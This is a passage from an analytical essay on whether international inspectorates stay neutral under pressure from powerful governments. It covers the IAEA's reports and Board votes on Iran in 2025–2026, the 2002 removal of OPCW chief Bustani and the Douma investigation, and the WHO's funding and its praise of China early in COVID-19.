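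The United States, Britain, France and Germany then brought a resolution to the Board, which found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Diplomats put the vote at 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Esfahan the day the bombing began. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that Iran had declared the plant just before the attack and that five months later the Agency still did not know its precise location.

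The vote probably didn't cause the strikes, although its timing made it look like a signal to attack. An air campaign of that size can't be prepared overnight, and Dolzikova notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for the strikes. The vote may still have made the attack easier to defend in public. To Iranians who believed that the Agency served Western governments, a report, a vote and then bombing within two weeks must have looked like confirmation.

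### Suspension, three more resolutions and a referral

Iran's parliament voted in late June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the Agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law days later. The law made any return of inspectors conditional on respect for Iran's sovereignty, security for its nuclear sites and scientists, and recognition of its right to enrich uranium. It left unclear who was supposed to give these assurances, as Dolzikova points out, and the Agency's secretariat could not have given most of them.

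Grossi and Iran agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran formally ended the agreement after the Board passed another resolution that November. The Iranian foreign minister blamed the vote, but Davenport reports that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, so the vote may not have been the main cause. Even so, the governments on the Board had given Iran a reason to shut out the inspectors, who had no vote in the decision.

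The Board passed two more resolutions in 2026, during a new war that began on 28 February:

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Urged full compliance and an account of the enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded complete information and access to verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
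| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The June 2026 figures come from the Agency's own statement, according to *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (Cakirtekin, 2026). Diplomats gave the Associated Press the vote count for the referral after a closed meeting, and *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026) adds that one country could not vote because it was behind on its dues. Reuters and Agence France-Presse reported the same numbers.

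Russia and China opposed all four resolutions. Board seats change at a conference each September, shortly after the date of the referral, so the same 35 states took part in the last three votes. Over those votes, a net four states moved from abstaining to voting in favour. Iran's accusations of bias evidently did not persuade these governments to keep abstaining, although a vote for a resolution may reflect American pressure or worry about the missing uranium more than any view of the inspectors.

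Before the strikes, the Agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a weapon. With further enrichment, this could supply about ten bombs. By June 2026, the Agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported the Iranian Foreign Ministry's argument that Iran's supposed non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which concerned the uranium traces and came before them. The argument is much stronger on access to the damaged sites. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA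 Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By September 2026 the Western governments' case combined the old complaint about the traces with the new one about access, which makes it easy for each side to answer only the part that suits it.

The referral achieved little at the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. In a joint statement with Iran, they said the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Eight days after the referral, they vetoed a US draft to extend for another year a panel of experts that was meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. They had already rejected eight candidates proposed by the UN Secretariat for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The American representative praised such panels as the council's main source of impartial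 reporting, while Russia said the draft had no legal basis because the sanctions had lapsed.

The council held a meeting on the referral on 27 October. Russia and China objected, but they could not veto a procedural vote and lost it 11 to 2, according to *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026), a report in the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan.

### Iran's charges and the Agency's answers

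Iran's main charge is that the Agency's reports prepared the way for war. In June 2025, shortly after Grossi said publicly that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, told him on social media that he had made the Agency a "partner to this unjust war of aggression". TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* (2025) reports that Baqaei said Grossi's statement came too late, because he had obscured the truth in a biased report. But the May report had already said something close to it, that there was no credible indication of an ongoing programme. If anyone obscured that finding, it was more likely the governments that quoted the rest of the report.

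Baqaei put the charge more carefully after the referral. In remarks that the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color published in Spanish, he said that Grossi had made the Agency a link in a chain from technical reports to political justification to war. This could be true even if every sentence in the reports were accurate. Four governments did base a resolution on the May report, and Iran says that Israel used the resolution as a pretext. But almost any accurate finding against a country helps its enemies, and an inspector who withheld a finding for that reason would be favouring the accused country.

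Iran also says Grossi kept silent when its nuclear sites were bombed. Taken literally, this is wrong, since Dolzikova writes that he repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear installations in both Iran and Ukraine. He also called for restraint and offered to travel to Iran with safety experts. Iran's foreign minister called his offer to visit the bombed sites "meaningless and possibly even malign in intent".

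Iran's delegation in Vienna made a more specific complaint in November 2026. Grossi had used the words "strongly condemns" after the death of a staff member at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies. The delegation asked why he did not use them in every case, according to Voice of Vienna's *Iran Accuses Nuclear Watchdog Chief of Picking Sides on Condemnations* (2026). An outsider could at least check this by comparing the wording of his statements after similar events, although a killing and a bombing raid are not very similar. The delegation also weakened its case by repeating that he had been silent about Iran.

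The charge about confidential information is the hardest to assess. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran's enemies were looking for information to use in further attacks, and that Iran should not have to hand over everything if the Agency cannot protect it. The report of his remarks by A News, a Turkish broadcaster, gave no example of a leak. The fear has some historical basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspectorate in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government there. There is a danger even without a leak, because once a state tells inspectors where its centrifuges are, the location is on record outside its control.

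It is hard to tell how far Iran withholds access to protect secrets and how far it does so to bargain. Pezeshkian told an American television channel in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If Iran's leaders believed that inspectors passed secrets to Israel, an agreement with Washington would hardly solve that problem. The offer therefore suggests that Iran also withholds access because it has little else left to trade. But an agreement might also end the bombing, which would make leaked information about Iran's sites far less dangerous.

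The Agency has since softened its tone but has not dropped its demand. In its report of 13 November 2026, it acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). It also said that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material. Six days later the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

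### Grossi's campaign to lead the United Nations

Grossi gave his critics specific grounds for criticism when he ran for UN Secretary-General without leaving his post. He confirmed his candidacy on 27 August 2025 in Washington, during a visit to brief American officials on Iran. A dozen senior diplomats and Agency staff told Bloomberg that his strategy relied on support from the Trump administration, according to UNN's *IAEA head Grossi wants to become UN Secretary-General and seeks Trump's support*. Grossi denied being the American candidate and said he needed everyone's support.

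Iran opposed Grossi becoming UN secretary-general that December. Its ambassador to the UN said that someone who had refrained from condemning the attacks was not neutral or independent enough for the post. *Иран не е съгласен Гроси да е генерален секретар на ООН*, a report of the speech in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that *Kayhan* had called for Grossi's execution. Grossi rejected the criticism and kept asking Iran to account for its uranium.

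His candidacy created a conflict of interest, regardless of how he behaved. A candidate for Secretary-General needs nine votes in the Security Council and must avoid a veto from any of the five permanent members, so an inspector who wants the job has a reason to please the United States, Russia and China. This does not show that he changed a finding, and the doubts about Iran were years older than his campaign. But a rule barring the head of an inspectorate from seeking another elected post while in office would have spared outsiders from guessing at his motives.

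Grossi's campaign for secretary-general has not gone as one would expect for an American favourite. He came second in the Security Council's eighth informal poll, with nine members in favour and four against, according to UA.News' *Rebeca Grynspan leads eighth UN secretary-general poll*. In the tenth, on 30 November 2026, seven members were in favour and eight against, including three permanent members. The ballots are secret, but at least one of those three must have been the United States, Britain or France, since the only other permanent members are Russia and China. When ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) appeared on 4 December, the council had not chosen anyone. Grossi was still formally in the race, but diplomats were concentrating on two other candidates.

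### Whether criticism from both sides is evidence of neutrality

Israel, like Iran, has accused Grossi of leaning to one side. In 2023 the Agency closed two of its inquiries into Iran, and Israeli officials accused it of capitulating to Iranian pressure. Al-Monitor reported that Grossi replied that the Agency never watered down its standards and called it "neutral", "impartial" and "technical". Three years later, according to JNS, Israel's foreign minister welcomed a Board resolution against Iran and called a referral "long overdue".

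In his updates on Zaporizhzhia, Grossi has refused to blame Russia for breaches of basic nuclear safety principles and for the harassment of staff. Dolzikova describes this as remaining apolitical, to Ukraine's "great exasperation". He has a practical reason for this, since Russian forces control the plant and could send away the Agency's experts there. The policy is impartial in that he would presumably treat another occupying power the same way, but it is less obviously objective. If the Agency knows who is harassing the staff, leaving this out makes its updates less informative and helps only the side responsible.

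Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that an organisation is neutral, though heads of organisations like to cite them as proof. If both sides complain about a neutral inspectorate in 90% of disputes and about a biased one in 60%, someone who initially thinks neutrality and bias equally likely should raise the probability of neutrality only from 50% to 60% after hearing both complain. These rates are invented, but the real rate for a biased inspectorate can't be very low, because even the favoured government usually wants more than it gets, and complaining takes little effort and may influence the next report.

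The complaints about the Agency are even weaker evidence of neutrality, because they concern different things. Israel objected to the closing of two inquiries in 2023, Iran to a report in 2025, and Ukraine to statements about another country. An Agency that yielded to Iran in 2023 and to the United States in 2025 would have drawn the same complaints from Israel and Iran. An Agency that tried to stay popular by following each decision against one side with a concession to that side would have drawn them too. That approach may look balanced, but it is political.

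Much of Iran's criticism concerns the use of the reports, the tone of Grossi's statements and his ambitions, and comparatively little of it shows a measurement to be wrong. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the Agency, trusted it selectively after the June 2026 resolution. In an interview in Iran International's *«خاتم الأنبياء»: إغلاق مضيق هرمز أمام ناقلات النفط والسفن التجارية*, he said that the Americans had attacked facilities whose peaceful nature the Agency itself had confirmed, but he also dismissed Grossi's warning about proliferation and called him a bureaucrat who could write whatever he liked. Israel was similarly selective, rejecting a decision that favoured Iran and embracing one that went against it.

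### Whether the report can be separated from the vote

Dolzikova offers the best defence of the Agency. She grants that Iran has a point about the Board, since the United States and three of its allies introduced the non-compliance resolution, the vote was not unanimous, and an earlier Board resolution had asked for the report. But she argues that none of this discredits the report's contents, which came from technical analysis by the secretariat's experts. She finds the claim that politics produced the report's conclusions unconvincing, because its concerns had appeared in many earlier reports under several Directors General.

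ElBaradei's record supports her more than she says. He was Director General in February 2006, when the Board first referred Iran to the Security Council over undeclared nuclear activities, and while the Agency's staff were documenting Iran's failures to cooperate. Three years earlier, he had contradicted the US government over Iraq. Anyone who thinks the Agency merely writes what the Americans want has to explain why it did so over Iran but refused over Iraq. One possible explanation is that the Agency gave way later or only over Iran, but that needs its own evidence.

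Dolzikova acknowledges several limits to the argument. She has raised the risk that some member states influence the secretariat's technical work. She has criticised Grossi for being too "forward leaning" on certain questions, which exposed the Agency's work to political use. She also accepts that technical assessments often have political consequences, even when nobody intends them.

Governments also help choose what the experts examine. The Board requested a report on Iran's past activities, and the sponsors of that request could guess roughly what it would contain. States with good intelligence services can tell inspectors where to search. Israel's prime minister publicly named one of the suspect sites in 2018, before the Agency took samples there. The uranium particles found there were real, but if inspectors follow accurate tips from only one side, their record over the years will be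 accurate but one-sided.

The NPT also creates an imbalance. Iran, as a member, has accepted inspections of its whole nuclear programme. Israel has nuclear weapons and never joined, so the Board cannot receive a comparable report about its programme. Baqaei complained that Grossi had made the Agency a tool of countries outside the treaty against those inside it. The inspectors cannot correct this imbalance because they can only check the promises a state has made. Iran can therefore regard the system as unfair without finding any errors in the Agency's reports, and better inspections would not answer that complaint.

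The strikes have also made cooperation look less worthwhile to other governments. Pezeshkian asked French President Emmanuel Macron what guarantee Iran would have against another attack if it cooperated, and Dolzikova calls the question entirely reasonable. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors may trust them completely and still conclude that their reports will not protect it, or may even help an enemy choose targets.

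## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

In 2002, three years before it failed to stop ElBaradei's reappointment, the United States removed the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. All members sit in its Conference, and 41 sit in its Executive Council. Russia opposed the 2002 dismissal and praised the organisation's independence. In 2018, when a majority gave the staff the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, Russia accused the organisation of politicisation.

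### The American case against Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Members re-elected him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early, for a term that would end in 2005. In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him, and in February it asked Bustani himself to resign. He refused.

The State Department circulated about 30 complaints against Bustani, mostly about money, staff morale and initiatives that it thought went beyond his job. *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, by the American representative Donald Mahley (2002), gave few details but included one damaging example. On 5 April Bustani had told every member's foreign minister that he would give no special treatment to the biggest contributors. According to Mahley, the United States received a private written offer the same day, in which Bustani proposed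 to replace his Australian deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States". If Mahley quoted it fairly, Bustani was willing to trade a senior post to keep his own, although this does not show that he would have traded an inspection result.

Bustani answered the complaints point by point in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). He pointed out that the United States had nominated all of the organisation's chief financial officers and that the auditors had never reported mismanagement. He blamed the cuts in inspections on inadequate budgets and late payments, including American ones. He also offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States declined.

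People with less at stake thought that both sides had a point. Several officials and delegates described Bustani as secretive and abrasive, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations*. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research centre on treaty verification. He wrote that the organisation's management left "a lot to be desired" but that the United States was partly to blame for its condition. The Americans probably didn't invent the complaints about management, but they do not explain why Washington refused an inquiry into those complaints.

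### Whether Iraq was the reason

Bustani says he was ousted because he had tried to bring Iraq into the treaty. According to him, Iraq and Libya signalled in late 2001 that they wanted to join, and his inspectors were planning a visit to Iraq for January 2002. He argued that they would have found no chemical weapons, which would have destroyed the American case for war. John Bolton, the undersecretary of state who led the campaign against him, insists that Bustani was ousted for incompetence. Bolton also said that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*.

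Bolton was wrong about the timing. In March 2002, a year before the invasion, an unnamed State Department official was already dismissing the argument as "silly", Disarmament Diplomacy reported. The American list of complaints also accused Bustani of seeking an inappropriate role in Iraq. The best evidence comes from Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat and Bolton's former deputy, who told the Associated Press in 2005 that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". She had no obvious reason to help Bustani, since she also thought he had overstepped his role.

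Iraq was probably the decisive reason for Bolton to seek Bustani's removal, and one of several for the rest of the U.S. government. Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* that another American official said the last straw was instead Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy. Bustani's claim about the war looks too strong, because other inspectors went to Iraq within the year and found no weapons, and the United States still invaded.

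### How 48 votes removed him

The Executive Council voted first on an American motion asking Bustani to resign. The vote was 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions, and the motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where a motion needs only two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. Bustani had warned governments that abstaining under this rule would help the Americans. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The organisation had 145 members at the time.

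Many of the governments that voted for dismissal or abstained may have been trying to save the organisation's budget, of which the United States paid 22%. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002) is an informal account of what Mahley told Americans on the OPCW's staff that March. He said that all American funding would end if Bustani stayed, and that Washington was prepared to "bring the Organization down". He also called the secretariat inessential, because the treaty would bind its members even without one. This is very close to what Stone calls structural power. The United States could do without the OPCW more easily than the other members could, or at least it convinced them that it could.

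### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the judges had no jurisdiction because the Conference had taken a political decision. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges replied that dismissing an international official before their term ends is an administrative act, even when the motive is political.

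The judges then set the dismissal aside. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from pressure only if the members cannot end it whenever they like. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing. The judges awarded him 50,000 euros for moral injury, 5,000 euros in costs and his salary up to May 2005.

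The judges decided the case on the lack of a fair process, so they did not rule on whether Bustani had managed the organisation badly or whether Iraq was the reason for his removal.

The award of damages to Bustani was also a weak deterrent. The OPCW had to pay, although the United States had led the campaign to remove him. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for about a year. Iran said after the vote to remove Bustani that members had lost "confidence in the independence of the Director-General". That worry was reasonable even if Pfirter treated every member fairly, because he and the members had seen how his predecessor lost the post.

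### The power to name attackers

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to destroy, but chemical attacks continued. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission that could determine whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. From 2015 a joint inquiry with the United Nations investigated who was responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State for others. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed the inquiry's renewal in the Security Council in late 2017.

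Britain then proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify the attackers. Someone had poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, as UN News (2018) recounts, and Britain had accused Russia of being the source of the poison. Members approved the plan that June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, and rejected five amendments, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict. The United States and the European Union supported it. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those that opposed it, Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported.

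The new power passed under the same voting rule that had removed Bustani:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast | Share of all members of the organ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March 2002: ask Bustani to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | 41% | Failed |
| Conference, April 2002: dismiss Bustani | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | 33% | Passed |
| Conference, June 2018: let staff name attackers | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 42% | Passed |

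Neither Conference decision would have passed under the Executive Council's rule. Both motions won the two-thirds majority the Conference requires, but their supporters could not claim that most member states had voted for them.

Speaking for Russia, Georgy Kalamanov told the Conference in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) that the decision would politicise and divide the organisation. Russia also argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that members would have to amend the treaty to create such a power. Supporters of the decision had brought the earlier inquiry's findings into the debate, and the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) objected that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a body it had not set up.

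Russia's legal objection in 2018, that the treaty did not provide for naming attackers, was at least consistent with its objection in 2002 that the treaty did not provide for dismissing a Director-General. But the argument is far from conclusive, because the treaty gives the Conference wide powers over anything within its scope, as the judges in Bustani's case had noted. Russia's alternative would also have left the decision with the Security Council, where Russia could veto any finding against Syria.

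### Douma and the leaked dissent

The OPCW's hardest test concerned an attack that took place before the vote. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. Russia and Syria said that rescue workers had staged the attack. The inspectors were therefore investigating a question on which four powerful members had publicly taken opposing sides, three of them by using force.

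The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It did not say who was responsible, but it found that the damage to two gas cylinders and the buildings around them was consistent with the cylinders having fallen from above. Only the government's side had aircraft there, so the finding pointed to the government.

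Two inspectors disagreed, and their objections leaked over the following months. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had compared the damage to the cylinders and the roofs and concluded that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. The other inspector, a chemist, had complained by email in June 2018 that managers had altered a draft report so that it misrepresented the evidence. He argued that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds and that the victims' symptoms did not look like chlorine poisoning. Another leaked email appeared to show a senior official ordering that Henderson's paper be removed from the organisation's records.

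The edited draft and the order to remove a paper suggest that managers handled dissent badly, but they do not show how the cylinders reached the roofs. That question depends on the engineering and chemical evidence.

The OPCW's inquiry, published in February 2020, did not settle either question. Its investigators examined the leak and found that both men had breached confidentiality. They also reported that Henderson had assisted the mission without being a member of it, which he disputes, and that the chemist had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, stood by the report and said that the two were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The chemist's early departure is a fair reason to give his view less weight, but the breaches of confidentiality are irrelevant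 to whether a cylinder fell from a helicopter.

In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak to the Security Council in support of the dissenting inspectors, but Western members led by Britain, France and the United States voted to keep him out. He had no first-hand knowledge of Douma, so the council lost little evidence. But the vote made it easier for Russia to claim that Western governments were hiding something.

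### The report of January 2023

The Investigation and Identification Team uses the 2018 power. In January 2023 it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders on Douma, and that the gas had killed 43 people whom it could name. The team considered whether someone had staged the scene and found that the evidence did not support this. In its account, one cylinder burst on impact and quickly filled the building with very concentrated chlorine, which offered an answer to the chemist's doubts about how fast the victims had died.

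This is a much better reply to the dissenters than the 2020 inquiry, because it deals with the cylinders and the gas. But the same organisation produced it, so someone who believed that managers had protected the 2019 report could suspect that they would protect it again. A panel of outside scientists with access to the samples, the engineering models and both inspectors would have been harder to dismiss.

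The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common for international commissions of inquiry. The team had already used it when it blamed Syria for attacks on the town of Ltamenah. The International Criminal Court applies the same test when issuing an arrest warrant, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard. Governments tend to quote findings based on reasonable grounds as though they were verdicts, although an honest expert could disagree with even a sound one.

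### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites that inspectors had never been able to enter. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria's delegate told the Security Council OPCW teams had visited 23 sites by January 2026.

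In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, which members had suspended five years earlier to punish it for chemical attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August the OPCW confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. The bombs were empty, and 19 of the 26 questions that staff had raised about Syria's original declaration remained open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

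These finds confirm what the staff had said for years, that Syria's declaration was incomplete. According to Syria's representative, they also include ingredients for sarin, which makes the earlier findings about sarin attacks somewhat more credible. The finds provide little evidence about Douma, where the weapon was chlorine from ordinary gas cylinders.

Witnesses and records could help more with Douma. After Assad fell, medical workers from the town told Agence France-Presse that his officials had pressed them to deny the attack to investigators. This weakens the testimony on which Russia relied, though the workers were now speaking under a government that had fought Assad. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the Conference in November 2026 that Syria had also given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents. Al-Saleh used to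 lead the White Helmets, the rescue group that Russia accused of staging the attack. Sceptics will therefore want original documents, such as flight logs that investigators can check against other records.

### Whether attribution cost the organisation its consensus

Disagreement spread quickly after the vote of June 2018. Reuters (2018) reported that in November members rejected a Russian-backed proposal by 82 votes to 30, then had to vote on the budget for the first time because Russia and its allies challenged it. That year's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed text. The Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018) attributes the failure to disputes over Syria, the earlier joint inquiry and the new power. The three previous review conferences had reached agreement, but the next one, in 2023, also failed to.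 The Executive Council also had to vote in 2020 when it condemned Syria over Ltamenah, according to HSToday.

The new power clearly worsened the division, especially by extending it to the budget, but did not start it. The Executive Council had already split over Syria in 2016, and at the review conference Syria objected to any mention of the joint inquiry, which had finished its work before the OPCW had the power to name perpetrators. Members would probably have fought over the conference's text even without the June 2018 decision.

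Keeping consensus would have let Syria and Russia decide whether anyone could name Syria as an attacker. A separate body could have named attackers using the OPCW's technical findings, which would probably have kept the dispute from affecting the budget. It would have done less to protect the inspectors' reputation. Russia criticised the Fact-Finding Mission over Douma even though it had no power to assign blame, because a finding about how the cylinders landed was enough to implicate Syria.

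The OPCW could more easily have avoided the damage from the leaks, by publishing the dissenting analyses in 2019 with a technical reply to each. Russia would almost certainly have rejected the report anyway, but the governments that had abstained in 2018 could have judged the argument for themselves. The organisation's main work continued despite the quarrel. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared by then, as OPCW inspectors watched.

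## The World Health Organization and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, depends on governments to report new diseases and advises the rest of the world on how to respond. Its experts can visit an outbreak only if the government invites them, whereas a treaty lets OPCW inspectors enter the sites that members declare. After COVID-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019, the WHO's leaders praised China in public while its staff complained in private that China was withholding data. China paid little of the WHO's budget at the time, and its influence came mainly from having information that the WHO needed. Many people nevertheless concluded that China controlled the organisation.

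### Who pays for the WHO

Each WHO member's dues depend mainly on the size of its economy. Dues covered 46% of the budget in 1990 but 16% in 2020–21, according to The Week's *WHO eyes fresh cash inflows as funding pressures mount after US exit* (2025). Governments, foundations and other donors give most of the rest voluntarily.

According to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), member states' dues provided 19% of the funding for its main programmes, donations without conditions 9%, and overhead charges on other donations 14%. The remaining 58% was at least partly earmarked.

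Earmarking leaves some work short of money. In March 2025 the WHO had or expected 108% of what it had planned to spend on widening access to health care, but only 62% of what it had planned for health emergencies. Donors can therefore shape its work without asking anyone to change a finding. The BMJ Group reports that more than half of the $5.5 billion that the Gates Foundation gave between 2000 and 2024 went to polio and vaccine-related projects. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, said in 2014 that her budget was "driven by what I call donor interests", according to Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020).

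The Independent listed the largest donors before the United States left. Euronews (2025) gives similar amounts in euros and dates them to 2024.

| Donor | Contribution in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| United States | 958 |
| Gates Foundation | 689 |
| Gavi, a vaccine alliance that the Gates Foundation also funds | 500 |
| European Commission | 412 |
| Germany | 324 |
| World Bank | 268 |
| United Kingdom | 215 |

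The Gates Foundation is probably the WHO's largest donor now. On 20 May 2025, WHO members approved a 20% rise in dues (Anderson, 2025, *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*). BusinessWorld wrote that this would make China the top state donor. China's dues were set to rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. Germany may still give more in total because it makes large voluntary contributions.

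Members want dues to eventually cover half of the WHO's budget. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Ethiopian who has led the WHO since 2017, said the aim was a WHO "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). Higher dues will make China's payments more visible, but dues probably give a country less influence than earmarked gifts of the same size, because it cannot choose what they fund. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) noted that China resisted the increase.

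China also promised an extra $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, nobody had found a record of any payment, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. China's higher dues would come to about $250 million over the five years, so if the promise includes them, half of the promised money is dues that China owes anyway.

### What officials said in January 2020

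According to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), the WHO thanked China throughout January 2020 for sharing the virus's genome "immediately" and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words". The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings in which WHO officials sounded much less satisfied. BusinessDay quotes Maria Van Kerkhove, the technical lead on the disease, complaining of "very minimal information", and the head of the WHO's China office saying that China was passing on news 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. Michael Ryan, who ran the emergencies programme, wanted to press China harder because he feared a repeat of the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, which China had at first concealed.

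WHO officials had good reason to complain about China's delays. Three Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the virus by 3 January, but the genome did not become public until 11 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*. China also held back detailed patient data for at least two weeks.

China confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. Tedros met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January and afterwards praised "the transparency authorities have demonstrated" in a message reproduced in The China Project's *COVID-19* (2020). He declared a global emergency on 30 January, a week after his committee of outside experts had split over whether to recommend one.

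The WHO was wrong to describe the release of the genome as "immediate" when it thanked China. Diplomats often flatter governments, and President Donald Trump had publicly thanked Xi for his "efforts and transparency" on 24 January, but other governments rely on the WHO for facts.

The report of a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts, who toured China for nine days in February, took the same tone. They wrote that Chinese people had responded to the restrictions "with courage and conviction". *How WHO Became China’s Coronavirus Accomplice* points out that China's highest court had threatened infected people who broke quarantine with three to ten years in prison, or worse if the consequences were serious. The mission's statement was probably true of many people, but it left out this reason for their obedience, which any government considering the same policy would have needed to know.

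### The search for the virus's origin

Member states asked Tedros in May 2020 to find the source of the virus. Under terms that the WHO agreed with China that July, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies and foreign experts would review and extend them. Seventeen foreign and 17 Chinese experts then had to agree on a joint report. The foreign team spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, two of them in quarantine. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said afterwards that China had refused to hand over the raw data on 174 early patients.

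The report, published in March 2021, rated it "likely to very likely" that the virus had reached people from bats through another animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had escaped from a laboratory. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign team, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. His account is much better evidence of influence than the WHO's praise of China, because it concerns the content of the experts' report rather than the organization's public statements. It does not show that the virus came from the laboratory.

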